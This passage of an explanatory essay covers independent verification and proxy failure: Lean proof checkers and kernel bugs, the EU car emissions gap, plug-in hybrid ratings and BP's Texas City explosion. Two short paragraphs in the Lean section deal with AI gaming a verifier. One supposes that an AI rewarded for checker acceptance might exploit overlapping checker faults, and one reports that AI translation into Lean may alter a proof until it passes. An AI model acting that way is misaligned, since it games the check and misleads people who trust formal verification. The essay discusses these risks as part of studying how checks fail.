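Lean accepts a proof if its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts it. A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through, so the volunteers also ran the proof through checkers that other people had written, some in other programming languages. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they came in. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to accept the whole proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

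Kernels can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the checker nanoda accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated faults and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

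Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Its author knows of no case in which a separate checker caught an error that the main one had missed, and argues that the extra machinery for separate checking has made kernels more complicated. This is Sagan's worry about safeguards in another setting. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct faults, so separate checkers still add protection if people keep them up to date.

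Both points seem fair, but multiplying the probabilities works only for accidental errors. Someone who keeps trying false proofs until one passes every checker is looking for the place where the checkers' faults overlap. An AI system rewarded whenever the checkers accept its proof might do the same. At the time of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a fault unasked, but AI models had become very good at finding them.

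Breitner built con-leche partly for this reason. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a fault, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into another language with a different compiler (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The two versions deliberately share an algorithm but differ in how they are compiled, which the formal proof does not cover. Con-leche still depends somewhat on Lean's official kernel, which checked its formal proof.

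A proof can pass any number of checkers without proving the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. It states that for natural numbers a, b and c, and n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because people can prove the wrong statement and every checker will accept the proof.

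The code may also prove less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, so a reader who assumes that "checked in Lean" refers to the main result is responsible for the mistake.

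The wording of the Riemann hypothesis was fairly easy to settle, because the formal statement is only a few lines long. It states that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at an input other than 1 or a negative even integer, the real part of that input is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a refereed paper, included a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, so the wording was worked out before there was a proof to tailor it to. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

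Other theorems are much harder to read. The statement of one recent computer-checked result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A formal check is also little evidence that a proof written in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean may change it until it passes. They report that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even if the two proofs differ, but people who want to learn from the written argument or reuse a step of it still have to check it themselves.

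### Making the checks differ

A team planning a second check can ask which methods, data, people and incentives the two checks would share. Few pairs of checks differ in all four.

| Pair of checks | Method | Data | People | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors and college engineers in Gujarat | Same | New samples from the same chimneys | Different | Different |
| Hubble's reflective and refractive null correctors | Different | Same mirror | Same division | Same |
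| Separately written programs | Different code, same specification | Same inputs | Different | Similar |
| OPERA's September and November results | Different pulses, same clock connections | New neutrinos | Same | Same |
| ATLAS and CMS | Partly different | Different collisions | Different | Rival teams |

A second check is most useful when it differs from the first where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. In Gujarat the main risk was dishonesty, so it made sense to send different people with different incentives, even though they used the same equipment (see the section on appointing an independent checker). OPERA needed a second clock far more than a second team. At Perkin-Elmer the instruments differed, but the people who read them worked in the same division, under the same deadline, and already trusted one of the instruments.

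It also helps if the second team can't see the first team's answer until it has finished its own work, as in a blind analysis (see the section on protecting research results). A crude second method is often good enough, because it is meant to catch large errors. Its precision matters much less than whether it is prone to different errors from the first method.

### Deciding beforehand what a disagreement will trigger

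Before either result comes in, the team should write down what each check should show if all is well and how large a difference between them would signal a problem. If the two methods have independent errors of sizes a and b, their results will typically differ by about √(a² + b²). For Hubble's reflective and refractive correctors, that would have been about 0.02 of a wavelength, and the actual discrepancy was nearly 20 times as large. If the team had written that number down beforehand, it would have been harder to blame the difference on an imprecise instrument.

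When two checks give different results, there is no majority to settle which is wrong, so somebody has to choose a safe response to use while people find out. Knight and Leveson describe two systems with such a response. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing flaps, and if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, the signals turn red when the outputs of two programs differ. In both systems, the second program provides useful protection even when nobody knows which program is right.

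If two inspectors each independently reject 5 per cent of sound pumps by mistake, and either can stop production, they will stop it for nearly 10 per cent of sound pumps. A manager who has not allowed time for these stoppages will soon start overruling the inspectors. Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should therefore investigate any disagreement, and nobody should dismiss a result as unreliable until they have tested the instrument on something whose true value they know. They should test the trusted instrument in the same way.

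The team also needs a rule for a check that gives no verdict. Two of the checkers that volunteers ran on the Riemann proof were older versions that could not handle one type of definition, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof. Sutherland listed them as "declined" and ran a newer version of one, which accepted the proof.

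## Watching for divergence and changing or retiring a measure

A plan for handling disagreements between a measure and its purpose is useful only if somebody keeps checking for them. The landlord in the heating example may have found that the sensor readings closely matched the temperature at the desks when he set the bonus, but the engineers then have every winter to find ways of raising the readings without warming the desks.

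### Signs that a measure has come loose

The most direct method is to keep a second measure that is closer to the goal and reward nobody for it. The landlord could put thermometers on ten desks, choose different desks each month, and subtract their average reading from that of the sensors in the same rooms. He should plot this gap, because a slowly growing difference is easy to miss when the two averages are plotted separately. Suppose the gap is normally 0.5 degrees and varies by about 0.3 from month to month. If it jumps to 4 degrees, one month's figures are enough to show the change. If it rises slowly to 0.7, no single month will look odd, but the average over a year varies by only about 0.09 (0.3/√12), so a year's figures would show the rise fairly clearly.

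Where a reward depends on a threshold, it also helps to compare the number of results just below it with the number just above. Suppose the sensor log has 12 readings just below 21 degrees and 60 just above. Two narrow neighbouring ranges should hold about 36 each, and chance would rarely change either count by more than eight or nine. The cause may still be innocent, since engineers who heat each room to 21 degrees and then stop would produce the same pattern. In Gujarat, it took repeat measurements to show that much of the cluster just under the pollution limit was false.

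Somebody should also look at individual cases. A random sample shows how common a problem is. If the engineers have moved a tenth of the sensors, 20 random visits have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that was moved. The cases with the best results need separate visits, because anyone using an effective trick will rank near the top.

### Official and real fuel consumption in Europe

European cars probably provide the longest public record of a measure diverging from its goal. Makers test new models on rollers in a laboratory, and since 2009 European Union (EU) law has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) that each maker's new cars may emit in that test. CO₂ is almost proportional to fuel burned, so drivers' records of the fuel they buy provide a second measure, which does not count towards the maker's limit. Below, "the gap" means the percentage by which real emissions exceed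 official ones.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined records of about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The gap between official and real-world emissions grew from about 8 per cent for cars of 2001 to 40 per cent in 2016 and 39 per cent in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Once the gap is included, the fall is only 10 per cent, from about 184 to about 165 grams.

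Tietge and colleagues cite studies that attribute most of the growth in the gap to makers optimising their cars for the test and using its loopholes. Before a test, for example, the maker supplies figures for the car's air and rolling resistance, which determine how hard the rollers push back. Independent testers measured higher resistance than the makers had declared, and one study estimated that this difference accounted for more than a third of the gap. The gap also tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model. Air conditioning, which was off during the test, contributed less, and any increase in wasteful driving was too small to explain the growth. Much of the makers' optimisation was legal, unlike Volkswagen's software.

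The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had met that year's CO₂ target two years early and the next was not due until 2020, so they had less reason to push the official figure down. That fits the idea that pressure to meet targets was driving the gap, but carmakers may also have run out of loopholes or become more careful after the Volkswagen scandal. Falling sales of diesels, which had larger gaps, may have contributed too.

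In September 2017 the EU began to introduce a new car emissions test that was meant to be closer to ordinary driving. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compares official CO2 values with on-road emissions, using reports from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their fuel use. For cars built in 2018, on-road emissions were 32.7 per cent above the official value under the old test and 7.7 per cent above it under the new one. The gap under the new test then rose to 14.1 per cent for cars built in 2022.

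The apparent change depends heavily on the starting estimate. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the group that exposed Volkswagen, produced all these reports. It originally estimated the 2018 gap at about 14 per cent, using roughly 500 cars. If it had kept that estimate, the gap would have appeared unchanged in 2022.

### Why two sources give two answers

Since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they burn and the distance they cover. Garages read the meters during servicing, some cars send the data wirelessly, and inspectors have also collected readings since 2023. The ICCT's latest report, by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, compares readings from about 8 million cars with drivers' reports:

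| Year of first registration | Gap in drivers' reports (no plug-ins) | Gap in meter readings (no plug-ins) | Gap in meter readings, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 11–12% | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 12% | 19% | 401% |

The report has no meter readings for cars registered in 2024, but drivers' reports suggest that the gap for ordinary cars had stopped growing by then.

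The figures in this table aren't directly comparable with those in the 2024 report, because the method changed. The 2026 report assumes slightly less CO₂ per litre of fuel, which by itself lowers 14.1 per cent to between 11 and 12, and it discards unusual records by a different rule. Joining the two sets of figures would make the gap appear to have shrunk. The 2026 report still puts the 2018 gap at about 8 per cent, so the growth since then looks slower than it did in the 2024 report.

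Díaz and colleagues say it is unclear why the meters show a larger gap than drivers' own reports do, but they think company cars are a likely reason. People who don't pay for their own fuel have less reason to save it, and company cars spend more time at motorway speeds. Under the old test, the gap for company cars was about 8 points larger than for private cars. Spritmonitor's users mostly own their cars, while companies register around 60 per cent of new cars in Europe. If the 8 points still hold, company cars would raise the meters' average by about 5 points (0.6 × 8), which is most or all of the 5 to 7 point difference between the two sources. Both sources can therefore be right. A family choosing a car should probably expect a gap of 12 per cent, while 19 per cent is the figure to use for estimating the effect on the climate.

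The meters are accurate enough for this purpose. ICCT's *Real-world accuracy requirements for vehicle on-board fuel and energy consumption monitoring* (2022) found them accurate to within 1.6 per cent in the laboratory, although EU rules allow errors of up to 5 per cent.

A bigger problem is which cars supply the readings. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first results, an average gap of 21.2 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. Heavy cars were overrepresented in those readings because they were more likely to send data wirelessly. With several more years of readings, the estimate for cars registered in 2021 fell to about 18 per cent. The 2023 figure has a similar weakness, because readings exist for only 13 per cent of that year's ordinary cars. Without an adjustment for the mix of models, it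 would have been almost 23 per cent instead of 19. A team that tracks a gap should expect its newest figure to be the least reliable.

The carmakers' association ACEA made a related objection to the 2024 report, calling the drivers' data "not fully representative" and saying that the meters had not been running long enough to show a trend, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The meters have since shown a rise of about 1.5 points in two years, much like the rise in the drivers' reports. Sources that give different sizes for a gap can still show it moving in the same direction, as long as the bias in each stays roughly constant.

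The Commission had assumed a gap of about 16 per cent when it planned its targets, because no laboratory test can reproduce all real driving, so a gap of 18 or 19 per cent isn't in itself evidence of proxy failure. The trend in emissions is more worrying. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent, but estimated real emissions fell by only 15 per cent. Among cars with exhaust emissions, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the estimated real figure by 1 per cent.

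### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on its engine, so its official emissions depend on a guess about its owner. This guess, the utility factor, is the share of distance that the car is assumed to cover on electricity:

official CO₂ = utility factor × CO₂ on battery + (1 − utility factor) × CO₂ on engine.

In the blog post *Good on Paper*, LeRaffl (2026) describes a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. Its official figure is 40 grams per kilometre with a utility factor of 75 per cent, and 120 with a factor of 25 per cent.

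Owners charge their cars much less than the rules assumed. The utility factor also increases with the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed meter data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. Its report, *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, found that they emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test. For cars registered a year earlier, the figures were 138 and 28, so real emissions had risen while the official figure fell.

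The percentage gaps for plug-in hybrids are so large partly because their official figures are so small. In the Commission's first data, their gap was about 12 times that of petrol and diesel cars in percentage terms, but only about three times in grams (100 against 32). Plug-in hybrids are still best reported separately, because including them raises the average gap for cars registered in 2021–2023 from 18 to 47 per cent, which describes neither kind of car.

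The EU had already decided to correct the utility factor in two steps, the first from 2025 and the second from 29 November 2026. The day before the second step was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission said the delay would give makers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer ranges. It also wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency", according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to update the utility factor regularly from January 2030, using real driving data.

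Large sums depend on the decision. A maker pays €95 per car registered for every gram by which its average exceeds its target, so missing by 5 grams on a million cars costs €475 million. The freeze would create a new threshold to watch. If many new models have an official range of 80 to 85 kilometres, that will show that makers have responded to the rule, but only the meters can show whether owners drive further on electricity.

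### The wrong second measure at Texas City

Besides output and cost, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, watched a second measure, the personal injury rate, which is the number of recorded injuries for a given number of hours worked. In 2004 the rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, although three people died in accidents there that year.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for about three hours without letting any out. The level gauge, which covered only about the bottom nine feet, showed about 8 feet of liquid and falling when the real level was close to 160 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not work. Liquid overflowed into the relief system and shot out of an open stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died in or near temporary offices the company had placed nearby, and 180 were injured.

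The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, found years of cost-cutting, worn equipment and neglected warnings. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. The board and the panel both concluded that BP had mistaken a low injury rate for control of its major hazards.

An injury rate mostly counts falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether an alarm on a tower works. Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10 with better gloves and handrails, while neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The injury rate will still show a large improvement in 19 years out of 20, because no explosion will happen in those years.

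The Baker panel recommended that BP track a combination of lagging indicators, which count failures that have happened, and leading indicators, which show whether the safeguards are in good order. The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard. The union left the drafting committee before the institute published the standard in 2010. It has four tiers:

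- Tier 1 counts the most serious escapes of dangerous material.
- Tier 2 counts smaller escapes.
- Tier 3 counts occasions when a safeguard had to act or a process went outside its safe limits.
- Tier 4 covers upkeep, such as overdue inspections and unfinished repairs.

These indicators track the hazard more directly than an injury rate does, but there is little evidence that they prevent disasters. Refineries adopted them without a comparison group, and major explosions still occurred, including those at Torrance, California, in 2015 and Philadelphia in 2019.

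Tier 1 escapes are also too rare to serve as a warning for a single site. A refinery that averages one a year has a 37 per cent chance of a year with none, and still a 14 per cent chance if its risk doubles. Tiers 3 and 4 provide more data, but they rely on staff reporting their own near misses and overdue repairs. If a manager's bonus depends on a low count, the easiest way to lower it is to stop reporting.

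The industry was slow to learn the distinction. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Company executives were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

### What to do about a gap

The least disruptive response is to recalibrate the measure by correcting it for the known gap. This works best when the gap is about the same for everyone. Among ordinary cars registered in 2021–2023, the average gap between official and real emissions was 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault. Suppose each sells a car with official emissions of 120 grams. The real figures would be about 131 and 151, but a single correction of 19 per cent would put both at 143, which is too high for Toyota and too low for Renault.

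Dornoff and colleagues therefore propose a separate correction for each maker, with a stricter target for any maker whose gap grows. EU law already requires the Commission to assess a scheme that would use real-world data to adjust makers' figures from 2030, and its report is due by the end of December 2026, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA). If such a scheme goes ahead, the meter reading will become a target too. Makers design the cars that contain the meters, and the rules allow an error of 5 per cent. Meters that all read 5 per cent low would turn a real gap of 19 per cent into a recorded one of 13 per cent (1.19 × 0.95 = 1.13). Regulators could bring the tolerance closer to the 1.6 per cent that the meters can achieve. They should also keep collecting drivers' fuel records, which would then be the measure with no reward attached.

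Adding a measure makes sense when the old one is accurate but leaves something out. BP's injury rate was a reasonable measure of injuries, so the refinery needed to keep it and also count faulty alarms.

Replacing a measure is better than correcting it when people have learned to exploit it so thoroughly that a correction would soon be out of date. The new European emissions test removed most of the old gap at once, but the gap began to grow again. AI developers have had to replace benchmarks within months for similar reasons. A replacement is easier to interpret if the old and new measures overlap. When the same cars were tested both ways, the new test gave CO₂ figures about 21 per cent higher than the old one, so researchers can convert between them and continue the record.

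A programme can also keep the measure but lower the stakes, with a smaller bonus or none. The plateau in the fuel gap after 2015 suggests that this may slow the damage, but it may also lose some real improvement. Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions of new cars fell by 12 per cent between 2009 and 2020, less than half the official fall, and the targets presumably caused some of that real reduction.

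The last option is to return to judgement, which gave a better warning than the numbers did before the Texas City refinery explosion. About two months before the explosion, consultants surveyed the refinery's staff and found an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The injury statistics did not contain that information, but managers could get it by asking staff.

### The case for keeping an imperfect measure

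Judgement also fails, often without leaving any record. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. A formula also treats identical cases alike, which a tired or prejudiced expert may not.

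Keeping a measure stable, even a faulty one, also makes trends easier to interpret. Europe's old emissions test had barely changed since the 1990s, which is partly why researchers could see the gap grow year by year. If regulators had revised the test every two years, it would have been harder to tell whether cars, drivers or the rules had changed. Carmakers also plan models years ahead and can reasonably object to frequent changes in the target. The Commission's appeal to continuity deserves some weight for that reason, but here continuity means keeping an official figure that is about a sixth of the real one.

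Sceptics can answer that Grove's comparison mostly concerns formulas that nobody was trying to beat, such as those a hospital uses to make predictions from patients' symptoms. The formulas' advantage might shrink or disappear under the kind of pressure that leads carmakers to design cars around the emissions test, and the review can't show how much would remain. A bad measure can also be worse than none if it reassures people. Managers at Texas City might have paid more attention to what their staff were telling them if they had had no safety statistics.

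These arguments are mostly about whether to reward a measure, which is a separate decision from whether to record it. If the landlord's sensors no longer show how warm the desks are, he can stop the bonus but keep logging the readings to compare this winter with the last. People may still treat a published number as the goal even when nobody pays for it, so he should print the desk temperatures beside the sensor readings.
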